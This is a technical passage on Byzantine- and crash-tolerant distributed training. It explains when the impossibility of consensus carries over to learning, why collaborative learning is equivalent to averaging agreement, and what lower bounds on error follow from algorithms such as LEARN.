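Critics argue that training does not need a common order. In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) call state machine replication impractical for training because the servers would have to repeatedly exchange vectors of several hundred megabytes over a network that is already the bottleneck. In their view, the models only have to reach good accuracy in the end, which is easier than consensus. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* adds that replicating the workers as well would require several of them to use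 the same batch of data, a problem if the data are private.

Designers of parameter servers had been relaxing consistency even when they only had to handle crashes. *Network-accelerated Distributed Machine Learning Using MLFabric* (2019) notes that existing systems passed updates along a chain of replicas, so traffic grew in proportion to the number of replicas. Some systems reduced this traffic by forwarding only the sum of several updates. MLFabric instead let the replica's model differ from the server's by a limited amount.

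The overhead argument against consensus is strong if the full updates go through the protocol, but much weaker if only their fingerprints do. Sending every gradient to several servers uses a lot of bandwidth in any replicated system, and the algorithm that El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and their co-authors propose does this too. In their asynchronous tests, the algorithm had a throughput overhead of 28 to 220 percent.

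With fingerprints, consensus mainly adds waiting time. If a decision takes ten message delays of a tenth of a second each, it adds one second. That would more than double the length of a step that takes less than a second, but it is less than 0.1 percent of a 20-minute round like those of Covenant-72B. In such a run, the participants already download the same updates, and a consensus protocol could replace the single validator's list of at most 20 names with very little overhead.

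## When does the impossibility of consensus carry over to learning itself?

Servers that choose every update with a deterministic consensus protocol may never finish some step. The training task may still be possible, because another algorithm might train the same model without consensus.

### The direction of a reduction

A training algorithm that calls consensus reduces learning to consensus. This shows that learning is possible wherever consensus is, but it doesn't settle whether learning is possible elsewhere. Del Pozzo and colleagues' aggregators, for example, train a model without running consensus.

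The impossibility of consensus carries over to a learning task if every algorithm that solves the task can be used to solve consensus. Each node turns its input bit into a loss function, the nodes train together, and each node computes its decision from its final model. If the decisions always satisfy agreement, validity and termination, this procedure is a consensus protocol. No deterministic consensus protocol exists for an asynchronous network where one node may crash, so no deterministic algorithm can solve the learning task there either.

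Whether the construction works depends on what the learning algorithm guarantees about the final models. Albouy, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Conditions for Binary-Output Tasks under Crashes*, point out that an impossibility proof for a weak version of a task also covers every stronger version. An algorithm for the weak version, however, may fail at a stronger one. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, call consensus "unnecessary" for learning. That is correct for the guarantee they define, but some stronger guarantees are as impossible as consensus.

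### Identical models

The next two reductions, one with squared losses and one with two valleys, are worked examples, not published theorems. In both, the model is a single number θ, each node has a private loss, and the learning algorithm is deterministic and always stops, even if one node crashes.

Let node j start with a bit x and train on the loss

$$L_j(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x_j)^2$$

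The average of these losses is lowest at the mean of the bits. Suppose the algorithm guarantees that all honest nodes end with exactly the same model, and that this model is x if they all started with x. Each node then decides 1 if its model is at least ½, and 0 otherwise. Identical models round to the same bit, which gives agreement. If the honest nodes all started with x, they all decide x, which gives validity. They would then have solved consensus, so no such algorithm exists.

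The argument depends little on the squared loss, because the impossibility theorem requires only that two outcomes be possible and does not require validity. A deterministic algorithm that always leaves all honest nodes with identical models therefore cannot tolerate a crash, unless it returns the same model in every run and so learns nothing from the data. Li and colleagues' DFL-C can keep its models identical because it is randomized.

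If the models may differ by up to 0.01, four nodes with the bits 0, 0, 1 and 1 might end with models between 0.496 and 0.504, and rounding would give some nodes 0 and others 1. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the models may fall on both sides of the new one too. No other rule for turning models into decisions can work either. Deterministic protocols for approximate agreement exist in asynchronous networks, and they meet the relaxed guarantee because their outputs are close together and lie within the range of the honest inputs, so the outputs equal x if all those inputs are x. If some rule could turn these outputs into a consensus decision, deterministic asynchronous consensus would be possible, which contradicts the impossibility result.

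The nodes could also settle for a small number of different models. Suppose that one node may crash. Every node sends its model to all the others, waits until it has n − 1 models, including its own, and keeps the one with the smallest fingerprint. It misses at most one model, so it keeps the one with the smallest or second-smallest fingerprint overall, and at most two different models remain. With f crashes, the same method leaves at most f + 1. No deterministic protocol can guarantee fewer if every final model must be one that some node proposed. This follows from results on k-set agreement, the task of choosing at most k of the proposed values, which is impossible with k crashes. Albouy and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper that for k of 2 or more, this impossibility depends on requiring the outputs to be among the inputs, whereas the impossibility of consensus does not.

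### A test based on the permitted outputs

*Extended Impossibility Results for Asynchronous Complete Networks* (Moran and Wolfstahl, 1987) gives a general test for when the impossibility carries over. Two lists of all nodes' outputs are adjacent if they differ at only one node. No deterministic protocol solves a task when one node may crash and the task meets two conditions. First, the permitted output lists fall into separate groups, with no chain of adjacent lists from one group to another. Second, the inputs can change from any permitted combination to any other, one node at a time, passing only through permitted combinations.

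The proof turns a protocol for the task into one for consensus:

1. The nodes run the protocol, but instead of stopping with an output, each node announces the output it would have given.
2. Each node waits for n − 1 announcements, including its own.
3. It works out which group the list belongs to. The missing output doesn't matter, because any two ways of completing the list differ at only one node and so belong to the same group.
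4. It decides 0 or 1 according to whether the number of that group is even or odd.

Different nodes may be missing different outputs, but they all identify the same group and make the same decision.

Electing a leader fails this test. With three nodes, the permitted lists are 100, 010 and 001, where 1 marks the leader, and any two of them differ at two nodes. A deterministic protocol therefore cannot guarantee that the nodes will elect one node whose update they all apply. Requiring identical models fails too, because changing one node's copy means the models are no longer identical.

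If the models may differ by 0.01, the permitted lists do form a chain. Starting with all models at 0, one can raise each node's model by 0.01 in turn, and repeat this until all are at 1. Moran and Wolfstahl note that this is why their impossibility proof does not apply to approximate agreement.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a task is solvable. Ofer Biran worked with Moran and Shmuel Zaks on a complete criterion for one crash. Albouy and colleagues report that later work proved that no procedure can determine for every task whether it is solvable with two or more crashes. Each definition of learning may therefore need its own proof.

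### Similar models at a true minimum

Requiring every model to be near a minimum of the loss can break the chain again. Give each node the loss

$$L_j(\theta) = \theta^2(1-\theta)^2 - 0.2\, s_j\, \theta$$

where s is +1 if the node's input bit is 1, and −1 if it is 0. The first term has two equally deep valleys, at 0 and 1, with a hill at ½ between them. The second term tilts this landscape towards the valley that matches the node's bit. Averaging the losses of several nodes leaves the valleys in place and averages the tilts.

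These losses all have the same second derivative, 2 − 12θ + 12θ², whatever the tilt, so every average of them has it too. It is negative between about 0.211 and 0.789. Since the second derivative cannot be negative at a local minimum, every local minimum of every average lies below 0.22 or above 0.78.

If all nodes have the same bit, only one valley remains. The first term's slope is at most 0.193 between 0 and ½, so a tilt of 0.2 removes the left valley. The table shows the average loss of four nodes.

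| Nodes with bit 1 | Local minima | Top of the hill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | none |
| 1 | −0.04 and 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.06 and 1.04 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.08 | none |

Suppose a learning algorithm guarantees that the honest nodes' models are within 0.1 of each other, and that each is within 0.1 of a local minimum of some average of the honest losses. The models may end up near either minimum, and the average may leave out the losses of slow nodes. Every honest model is then below 0.32 or above 0.68. Two models on different sides would be at least 0.36 apart, which would break the guarantee, so all honest models are on the same side and round to the same bit. If all nodes started with 1, the only minimum is at 1.08, so every honest model is at least 0.98 and every honest node decides 1. The same reasoning works for 0.

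This is again a consensus problem, so no deterministic algorithm can give this guarantee if one node may crash. Allowing small differences between the models no longer helps, because the hill separates the permitted outcomes.

The example also works with a well-behaved loss. The curvature of θ⁴ grows without limit, which violates a standard assumption in the theory of training, but continuing the loss as a parabola outside the interval from −1 to 2 bounds the curvature without changing the minima or the argument.

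### Ways around the two valleys

El-Mhamdi and colleagues define collaborative learning as reaching models that are close together, with a small gradient of the average loss at the average model. The gradient is small if it is at most about C times K, where C is a constant and K is the largest difference between two honest nodes' gradients at the same model. The definition does not require reaching a minimum. They prove that this task is equivalent to averaging agreement, which is weaker than consensus.

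In the two-valley example, K is 0.4 if the honest nodes have different bits and 0 if they all have the same bit. Suppose each node starts at the minimum of its own loss, which is at −0.08 or 1.08, and the nodes run approximate agreement on these numbers. If all the bits are the same, the nodes stay at their common minimum, where the gradient is 0. Otherwise they end somewhere between the two numbers. The first term's slope there is at most 0.2 in magnitude and the average tilt is less than 0.2, so the gradient is less than 0.4. The protocol therefore meets the definition with C = 1, even though reaching a minimum is impossible for the same losses.

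However, the nodes may end on top of the hill. With two nodes on each side, the gradient at ½ is zero, although the average loss is 0.0625 there and 0 in both valleys. Even on one machine, the usual guarantee for neural networks is a small gradient, because finding the lowest point of such a loss is hard. In practice, random noise in the gradients tends to push a model off a hilltop.

Randomness also offers a way around the impossibility. If a learning algorithm makes random choices, the reduction gives a randomised consensus protocol, which can exist. The nodes could use a shared coin to choose a valley. But an algorithm that stops in every run still cannot meet the two-valley guarantee in every run. If it did, one could fix all its random choices in advance and obtain a deterministic consensus protocol, which is impossible. A randomised algorithm must therefore have either a small probability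 of failure or some runs that never end. The requirement of n ≥ 3f + 1 for Byzantine nodes still carries over to randomised algorithms.

The reductions also assume that each node can tell when it has finished. Suppose that nodes fail only by crashing, and that each one forwards every bit it learns of. Each node also keeps moving its model to the lowest point of the average loss for the bits it has, choosing the left valley in a tie. All working nodes eventually have the same bits and therefore the same model. But no node can ever tell that training is complete, because another bit may still be on its way.

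### An impossibility theorem for optimisation

*Asynchronous Convex Consensus in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2014) gives a reduction of this kind. All nodes know the same cost function c, and each node's input is a point in d-dimensional space. The nodes look for a point with a low cost within the region that the correct inputs span. Up to f nodes are faulty. A faulty node follows the algorithm but may start with an incorrect input and may crash.

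They asked for four properties:

- Validity: every output lies in the convex hull of the correct inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them. In one dimension, this is the range from the lowest to the highest.
- ε-agreement: the outputs of any two fault-free nodes are less than a chosen distance ε apart.
- Weak β-optimality: the costs of these outputs differ by less than a chosen β. In addition, if at least 2f + 1 nodes have the same input x, no fault-free node's output costs more than x.
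- Termination: every fault-free node finishes in finite time.

If 2f + 1 nodes have input x, the nodes can recognise x as a permitted point. Even if f of those 2f + 1 are slow, every node can still hear from the other f + 1, at least one of which is fault-free.

Tseng and Vaidya proved that no deterministic algorithm has all four properties in an asynchronous network with n ≥ 4f + 1. Their proof uses one dimension and the cost

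$$c(x) = 4 - (2x-1)^2 \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 1$$

with a cost of 3 everywhere else. Between 0 and 1 the cost rises from 3 to 4 and falls back to 3, so the two ends are the only cheapest points in that interval.

Let every input be 0 or 1. With at least 4f + 1 nodes, at least 2f + 1 have the same input, and that input has a cost of 3. Weak optimality then requires every fault-free node to output a point with a cost of at most 3. Validity restricts the outputs to the interval from 0 to 1, where only 0 and 1 have a cost that low, so each fault-free node outputs 0 or 1. If ε is less than 1, one fault-free node cannot output 0 while another outputs 1, so they all output the same value. By validity, that value is the input of some fault-free node. The nodes have therefore reached exact consensus, which is impossible.

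Although all the nodes know c, they can't avoid the problem by agreeing in advance to prefer 0, because validity forbids 0 if all the correct inputs are 1. The nodes would still have to agree on whether 0 is permitted, which depends on inputs that may arrive late or be incorrect.

Tseng and Vaidya also gave an algorithm that has every property except ε-agreement. The nodes first agree approximately on a region inside the hull of the correct inputs, and each node then picks the point that minimizes the objective function over its own version of the region. Suppose one node ends up with the interval from 0 to 0.99 and another with the interval from 0.01 to 1. The intervals are almost the same, but the minimum is at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second. The function equals 3 at both points, so the nodes reach the same value with solutions that are far apart. Two trained models can likewise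 have equal losses and very different parameters.

The theorem leaves open whether the four properties are achievable together in one dimension with 3f + 1 to 4f nodes (exactly four when f = 1), and Tseng and Vaidya did not know the answer. In two or more dimensions, the properties are never achievable together, because validity and ε-agreement alone already require at least 4f + 1 nodes. The two-valley reduction doesn't settle the one-dimensional case, because it assumes a different guarantee. The reduction needs no minimum number of nodes, since its losses force every model into a valley regardless of how many nodes have the same input.

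### When all nodes have the same data

In the reductions so far, each node knows something that the others need. *Asynchronous Fully-Decentralized SGD in the Cluster-Based Model* (Attiya and Schiller, 2022) studies nodes that can all draw examples from the same data and therefore have the same loss. These nodes may crash but are never Byzantine.

If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at at least some fixed rate everywhere, it has a single minimum. In Attiya and Schiller's algorithm for this case, each node repeatedly takes a gradient step on a random example, sends its new model to all the others, and replaces its model with the average of the first b models it receives for that step, where b can be anything up to n − f. After T steps, the expected squared distance of each model from the minimum is proportional to 1/(bT), the same rate as on one machine that uses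 b examples per step.

The algorithm tolerates any number of crashes as long as one node survives. It also works if the network splits into groups that never communicate, because every gradient step brings their models closer together. For example, two isolated nodes might minimize the loss ½(θ − 3)² with models that start at 0 and 10. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, each step reduces the distance between the models by 10 percent, so after 50 steps they are about 0.05 apart. The nodes don't have to choose a result together, because the data alone determine it.

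Strong convexity is not enough to make the nodes agree if their data are private. The losses ½(θ − x)² in the squared-loss reduction are strongly convex, but if two nodes with the bit 0 lose contact with two nodes with the bit 1, the first pair trains its models to 0 and the second pair to 1.

Other losses can be a problem even with shared data. Attiya and Schiller give the example

$$Q(x) = -x^2 e^{-x^2}$$

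which has two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1, and a hilltop at 0. Training starts at 0, where the true gradient is zero and the noisy gradient points left or right with equal probability. Everywhere else the gradient is exact, so the first step determines which minimum the run reaches.

Suppose half of the nodes can crash, for example two out of four. As in the partition argument for consensus, the scheduler splits the nodes into two pairs and delays all messages between the pairs until both have finished. Each pair reaches −1 or 1 with probability ½, independently of the other, so half the time the pairs end up 2 apart. The expected squared distance between their models is therefore 2, and no algorithm can guarantee less.

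This is a partition argument, not a reduction from consensus, so it is stronger in some respects than the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. It applies to randomised algorithms, even when the scheduler must fix the order of events in advance, without seeing any messages or random choices. But it requires that half of the nodes may crash, not just one.

If a majority of the nodes survive, they can again reach similar models. For smooth losses, convex or not, Attiya and Schiller add several rounds of approximate agreement after every gradient step. Because any two majorities share a node, these rounds bring the nodes' models closer together. The algorithm guarantees a small expected gradient at every node, and the number of communication rounds it needs exceeds the number of steps one machine needs by only a logarithmic factor. This result doesn't contradict the two-valley reduction because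 it doesn't guarantee a minimum.

Shared memory can let a system tolerate more crashes. In Attiya and Schiller's model, the nodes in each cluster share a memory, and one surviving node can represent its whole cluster. With nine nodes in three clusters of three, any four survivors represent at least two clusters, or six of the nine nodes, so the system tolerates five crashes instead of four.

The partition theorem also assumes that the distributed algorithm reaches each minimum at least as often as ordinary SGD does on one machine. An algorithm that always stepped to the right from 0 would bring both pairs to 1, but it would no longer behave like SGD. The proof also requires the two pairs to make independent random choices. Nodes that drew the same examples from a shared random seed would follow the same path without exchanging messages, but each node would do all the computation itself.

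## Is learning equivalent to a weaker form of agreement, and what stays impossible?

When the data are private, nodes cannot rely on the data alone to make their models similar, so they need some form of agreement. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that collaborative learning is equivalent to averaging agreement. An algorithm for either task can be used to solve the other with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging agreement is possible in an asynchronous network, but only up to a certain accuracy, so the same limit applies to learning.

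### What the learning task requires

Each of the h honest nodes has its own loss, and the average of these losses is L̄. The nodes finish with models whose average is θ̄ and whose diameter, the largest distance between any two of them, is Δ(θ). An algorithm solves C-collaborative learning if, for every δ > 0 and whatever the Byzantine nodes do,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\theta)^2 \le \delta^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \bar L(\bar\theta)\|^2 \le (1+\delta)^2\, C^2 K^2$$

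The symbol E stands for the expected value over the algorithm's random choices, such as which examples it draws. K measures how much the nodes' data differ:

$$K = \max_{j,k}\,\sup_{\theta}\,\|\nabla L_j(\theta) - \nabla L_k(\theta)\|$$

The user can make the models as similar as desired by choosing δ, but the bound on the gradient never falls below CK, however small δ is. The constant C depends on the algorithm, and better algorithms have a smaller C.

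The definition makes four assumptions about the losses:

- No loss is ever negative.
- The losses are smooth, so moving the model by some distance changes a gradient by at most L times that distance.
- The noise in a gradient computed from one example has a variance of at most σ², and different nodes draw their examples independently.
- The nodes know an upper bound on the loss of the starting model. For images this is usually easy to find, because pixel values have a limited range.

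One baseline for judging C is a node that ignores all the others and trains to a minimum of its own loss. At that minimum, its own gradient is zero and every other honest node's gradient is at most K, so the gradient of the average loss is at most K(h − 1)/h. An algorithm guarantees a smaller gradient than this only if its C is below (h − 1)/h.

K can be infinite, which makes the guarantee empty. For example, if two nodes have the losses ½θ² and θ², their gradients are θ and 2θ, and the difference grows without limit as θ grows. Linear regression usually has this problem when the nodes have different data, unless they keep their models within a fixed region.

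The definition also covers personalised learning, in which each node trains its own model but keeps it close to a shared model θ. For a given θ, let L_j(θ) be the lowest total node j can achieve when it adds its private loss to a penalty that grows with the squared distance between its own model and θ. Finding the best shared model again means minimising the average of the L_j.

### Averaging agreement

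In averaging agreement, every honest node starts with a vector x_j and ends with a vector y_j. The nodes also receive a whole number N that sets the precision. An algorithm solves C-averaging agreement if, for every N, all inputs and every attack,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(y)^2 \le \frac{\Delta(x)^2}{4^N} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|\bar y - \bar x\|^2 \le C^2\,\Delta(x)^2$$

For a deterministic algorithm, this means the diameter halves N times while the mean of the honest vectors moves by at most C times the initial diameter. The same C must hold for every N, so an algorithm can't keep bringing the vectors closer together by letting their mean drift without bound.

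Approximate agreement instead requires every output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs. As Attiya and Schiller recount, tolerating f Byzantine nodes then takes more than f(d + 2) nodes in d dimensions. For a model with a billion parameters, tolerating one Byzantine node would take over a billion nodes.

Averaging agreement requires the mean of the honest nodes' vectors to stay within C times the diameter of their inputs from its initial value, but it lets the vectors leave the convex hull of those inputs. Suppose three honest nodes hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their hull is a triangle that does not contain the coordinate-wise median, (0, 0, 0). The median is 0.58 from the mean and the diameter is 1.41, so the error is 0.41 times the diameter. No point in the hull is further from the mean than the diameter, so any algorithm for approximate agreement also solves averaging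 agreement with C at most 1.

A robust aggregation rule doesn't guarantee that the nodes' vectors converge. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) analyses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors. Nodes that repeatedly apply this rule may never converge, because different nodes receive different vectors.

### LEARN: training with averaging agreement

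El-Mhamdi and his co-authors call their training algorithm LEARN. All honest nodes start from the same model, which they generate from a common random seed. In iteration t, they do the following:

1. Each node estimates the gradient of its own loss at its own model.
2. The nodes run averaging agreement on these gradients with N equal to log₂ t, rounded up. This divides the diameter of the gradients by at least t.
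3. Each node moves its model against the gradient it obtained, with a step size of η = δ/(12L).
4. The nodes run averaging agreement on their models with N = 1, which halves the diameter of the models.

After T iterations, the nodes use a common seed to pick one of the iterations at random, and each returns its model from that iteration. They must all pick the same iteration because models from different iterations may be far apart.

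The two calls to averaging agreement solve different problems. Without step 4, the differences between the nodes' updates, about ηK/t in iteration t, could add up without limit, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … diverges. Without step 2, each iteration would add a difference of about ηK, so the models would stay about that far apart, and each halving of the distance could move their mean by a similar amount.

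With both steps, and ignoring noise, the diameter D of the models follows

$$D_{t+1} \le \frac12\left(D_t + \frac{\eta\,\Delta(g_t)}{t}\right)$$

where Δ(g) is the diameter of the gradients before step 2. This is at most K + 2LD, so it approaches K as the models draw together. If it were exactly K, the bound on D would start at 0, rise to 0.5ηK, and fall to about 0.13ηK by iteration 10 and 0.01ηK by iteration 100. The halving removes old differences faster than new ones arrive, and D shrinks roughly as ηK/t. With noise included, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the expected squared diameter is at most a constant divided by t².

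This precision takes little extra work, because N grows only with the logarithm of t. Iteration 1,000 requires 10 halvings of the gradients' diameter, and iteration 1,000,000 requires 20.

### Why the gradient ends up at about CK

To find out where training leads, the proof follows the average model θ̄. In each iteration θ̄ moves as if a single machine had taken a gradient step on L̄ with some error e. This error has four sources:

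| Source of the error | Size | As training goes on |
|---|---|---|
| The nodes compute their gradients at slightly different models | at most L times the models' diameter | vanishes |
| The gradients are noisy | depends on the batch size | shrinks as the batches grow |
| Halving the models' diameter shifts their mean | at most C times their diameter, divided by η | vanishes |
| Averaging agreement shifts the mean of the gradients | at most C times the gradients' diameter | stays at up to about CK |

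Only the last source remains. For a smooth loss and a step size of at most 1/L,

$$\bar L(\bar\theta_{t+1}) \le \bar L(\bar\theta_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\bar L(\bar\theta_t)\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\|e_t\|^2$$

As long as the gradient is larger than the error, the loss falls. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the gradient can't stay larger forever. Adding up this inequality over T iterations gives

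$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla\bar L(\bar\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,\bar L(\bar\theta_1)}{\eta T} + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|e_t\|^2$$

As T grows, the first term on the right vanishes and the second approaches at most C²K². The sum bounds the average over all iterations, not any single one, so the nodes return a random iteration, whose expected squared gradient equals the average on the left.

This argument requires the draw to be independent of the attack. The paper fixes the common seed in advance, yet it also assumes that the adversary knows the whole algorithm. Byzantine nodes that knew the chosen iteration could time an attack so that the models were on a steep slope at that moment. A shared coin revealed only after the last iteration could prevent this. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors suggest that returning the last model may be more efficient in practice, although their proof doesn't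 cover it.

The number of iterations grows as 1/δ³ and the largest batch as 1/δ². Making δ ten times smaller therefore takes about a thousand times as many iterations, with batches up to a hundred times as large. The nodes can calculate T in advance from L, K, the bound on the initial loss and the other constants, so each can stop after T iterations. Attiya and Schiller point out that this iteration count leaves out the extra communication rounds inside averaging agreement. Because the precision grows, the number of rounds exceeds the number of iterations by a factor that grows with log T.

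The theorem requires K > 0. If all honest nodes draw from the same data, K is zero, and the definition would require a gradient of exactly zero, which noisy training can't reach in finite time. For this case the paper gives a simpler algorithm, HOM-LEARN, which omits the agreement on gradients and only halves the diameter of the models. It can make the gradient as small as the user likes, because the honest gradients differ only through noise and the small distances between the models. Larger batches reduce the noise and repeated halving reduces the distances, so the Byzantine nodes can shift the result less and less.

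### From learning back to agreement

The other direction of the equivalence is short. Suppose the nodes have a learning algorithm and want to run averaging agreement on the vectors x_j. Each node trains on the loss

$$L_j(\theta) = \tfrac12\|\theta - x_j\|^2$$

whose gradient is θ − x_j. At any θ, the gradients of two nodes differ by the difference between their vectors, so K is exactly the diameter Δ(x). The gradient of the average loss at θ̄ is

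$$\nabla\bar L(\bar\theta) = \bar\theta - \bar x$$

so a bound on the gradient is also a bound on how far the mean has moved. If the algorithm keeps the gradient below (1 + δ)CK, the mean moves by at most (1 + δ)C times the diameter. With δ no larger than Δ(x)/2^N, the final models are also as close together as averaging agreement requires.

The published proof sets δ from Δ(x), which the nodes don't know. This hardly matters if the inputs are all 0 or 1, because any two different inputs are then 1 apart and δ = 2^−N is small enough. If the honest inputs are all the same, K is zero and the mean of the models must equal the common input exactly, but the individual models may still be up to 2^−N apart. The limits on C and n given below still hold, since their proofs use only zeros and ones and N can be as large as desired.

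### Why the consensus theorem still holds

Deterministic algorithms can solve averaging agreement in asynchronous networks. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors give two, one with a nearly optimal C when Byzantine nodes are rare and one that works whenever n exceeds 3f by any fixed fraction of f. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, because repeatedly halving the distance between vectors doesn't guarantee that they become equal. After 30 halvings, vectors that started 1 apart may still differ by about a billionth.

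Even though computers store numbers with limited precision, no number of halvings is guaranteed to make all copies identical. Suppose every output must be a multiple of some smallest unit s. Two different multiples are at least s apart, so outputs that differ by less than s must be identical. No deterministic algorithm for this task can guarantee identical outputs, so none can guarantee a difference smaller than s. The nodes have to use more digits as N grows, or accept that their results may differ in the last digit.

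### When nearly everyone seems to agree

The limits on averaging agreement follow from a fact that El-Mhamdi and colleagues call quasi-unanimity. Suppose an honest node starts with x and hears from only q nodes, including itself. If q − f of them behave like honest nodes that started with x, the honest node must output x.

The other f nodes it has heard from may all be Byzantine. The n − q nodes it has not heard from may be honest but slow, and may also have started with x. In that case, all honest nodes started with x, so the initial diameter was 0 and the mean was x. Averaging agreement then requires the outputs to be identical and their mean to equal x, so every honest node must output exactly x. Our node can't rule this case out, and it can't wait for more messages, because the silent nodes may have crashed.

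The node itself must have started with x, since otherwise it would know that the honest inputs were not all x. The published lemma omits this condition. The condition holds wherever the lower bound on C uses the lemma, but not in the paper's proof that n must exceed 3f, so that proof needs a different argument.

### Seven nodes, two of them ignored

Take n = 7, f = 1 and q = 6. Node G is Byzantine and the other six are honest. Nodes A, B, C and D hold 0, and nodes E and F hold 1. The honest inputs have mean 1/3 and diameter 1.

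G follows the protocol as if it were honest and held 0. The scheduler delays all messages from F until A, B, C and D have finished. These four nodes receive messages from five nodes that seem to hold 0 (themselves and G) and from one that holds 1 (E). Based on these messages, E could be the Byzantine node and all the honest nodes, including F, could hold 0, so by quasi-unanimity the four nodes must output exactly 0.

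E and F must end up within 2^−N of them, so the mean of the outputs approaches 0 as N grows. The mean of the honest inputs is 1/3, so the error approaches a third of the diameter, and no algorithm can achieve a C below 1/3 in this network.

G sent only messages that an honest node with input 0 could have sent, so checking them against the protocol would not expose it. E and F did nothing wrong, but the result ignores both, E because it looks dishonest and F because it is slow. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors acknowledge this as a limitation of all Byzantine learning algorithms, which filter out outliers and so may discard minorities with very different views.

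The same construction works in general. Let q − 2f honest nodes hold 0 and the remaining h + 2f − q hold 1. The f Byzantine nodes act as if they held 0, and the scheduler lets the nodes with 0 hear from only f of those with 1. The nodes with 0 must output 0, so

$$C \ge \frac{h + 2f - q}{h}$$

A larger quorum lowers this bound. The largest possible quorum is q = n − f = h, which gives a bound of 2f/h. If the nodes in the example waited for five messages instead of six, the bound would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

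Because the two problems are equivalent, this limit also applies to learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that, for any ε > 0, no asynchronous algorithm can solve collaborative learning with C = 2f/h − ε. The table compares this bound with the one for networks where every message arrives on time, and with a node that trains alone. All three columns are in multiples of K.

| Nodes | Byzantine nodes | Asynchronous: C at least 2f/h | Messages on time: C at least f/h | A node at its own minimum: at most (h − 1)/h |
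|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

When f of n = 3f + 1 nodes are Byzantine, the asynchronous bound equals the value for a node that trains alone, so in the worst case collaboration can't guarantee a smaller gradient of the average loss. Collaboration would still make the models similar and could reduce noise. With 10 Byzantine nodes among 100, the bound allows a gradient more than four times smaller than the value for training alone.

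These are worst cases, in which an adversary knows all the inputs and chooses the delays accordingly. They also compare the result with the true mean, which no algorithm can determine. Cambus and Melnyk introduced a less strict measure, which *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* adopts. This measure compares a result with the best one an algorithm could reach without being able to identify the Byzantine vectors.

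### With n ≤ 3f, learning is impossible

If a third or more of the nodes are Byzantine, no value of C is achievable. The partition argument for consensus carries over, with quasi-unanimity in place of validity. The scheduler can separate a group of f honest nodes that hold 0 from a group of f that hold 1, while the Byzantine nodes act towards each group as if they shared its input. The first group must then output exactly 0 and the second exactly 1. The diameter is still 1, so the nodes have not halved it even once.

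In the learning version, each node has the loss ½(θ − x)². The first group's models end within δ of 0 and the second group's within δ of 1, so models from different groups are at least 1 − 2δ apart. When δ < 1/3, this violates the requirement that the models be within δ of each other.

For synchronous networks, El-Mhamdi and his co-authors require only n ≥ 2f + 1 for the second of their algorithms. The ring argument of Fischer, Lynch and Merritt shows that approximate agreement needs at least 3f + 1 nodes even when messages arrive on time. The two results are compatible because the algorithm relies on a broadcast that prevents a Byzantine node from sending different vectors to different nodes. With fewer than 3f + 1 nodes, such a broadcast needs signatures or a channel that delivers the same message to every node.

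### Random choices and consensus don't lower the bounds

Both bounds also hold for randomised algorithms, even though random choices make consensus possible in asynchronous networks.

If all honest nodes start with 0, the right-hand sides of both conditions for averaging agreement are zero, so the expected squared diameter and the expected squared error are zero too. Since neither squared quantity can be negative, both are zero with probability 1, and every honest node outputs 0 with probability 1. In the seven-node example, G can make its own random choices just as an honest node would. A, B, C and D then receive messages with the same probabilities as in a network where all honest nodes hold 0, so they output 0 with probability 1. The expected squared distance of E's and F's outputs from theirs is at most 4^−N, so the mean again ends up near 0 instead of 1/3.

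Random choices don't help because the nodes lack information. A can't learn from a coin flip whether E or G is the Byzantine node, or what F would have sent.

For the same reason, adding consensus to a training algorithm doesn't improve the worst case. Li and colleagues' DFL-C gives all nodes the same set of updates, but in the example this set could consist of the inputs of A, B, C, D, E and G. All nodes would then compute the same result, but it would be just as far from the honest mean.

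Partial synchrony doesn't lower the bound either, because the scheduler can still delay F's messages until A, B, C and D have finished. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022), which studies asynchronous communication with f < n/3, also treats an arbitrarily small error as generally impossible when the nodes' data differ.

### How much of the error comes from lying

If every message arrives on time, F can't go missing, but the Byzantine node can still lie. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains a short proof that this makes some error unavoidable. Suppose a server receives all seven vectors, six of which are 0 and one is 1. If the sender of the 1 is Byzantine, all honest vectors are 0 and the server must output 0. If one of the other six is Byzantine, the honest mean is 1/6. The server receives the same vectors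 in both cases, so it outputs 0 in both, and in the second case its error is 1/6 of the diameter. In general, the error can be f/(n − f) = f/h of the diameter.

This example also explains the lower bound of f/(n − 2f) on the constant κ, which measures a rule's squared error relative to the honest vectors' mean squared distance from their average. Here the squared error is 1/36 and the mean squared distance is 5/36, so the ratio is 1/5. In the asynchronous example, they are 1/9 and 2/9, so the ratio is 1/2. The general asynchronous bound on κ is 2f/(n − 3f), which grows much faster as the number of Byzantine nodes approaches a third of all nodes.

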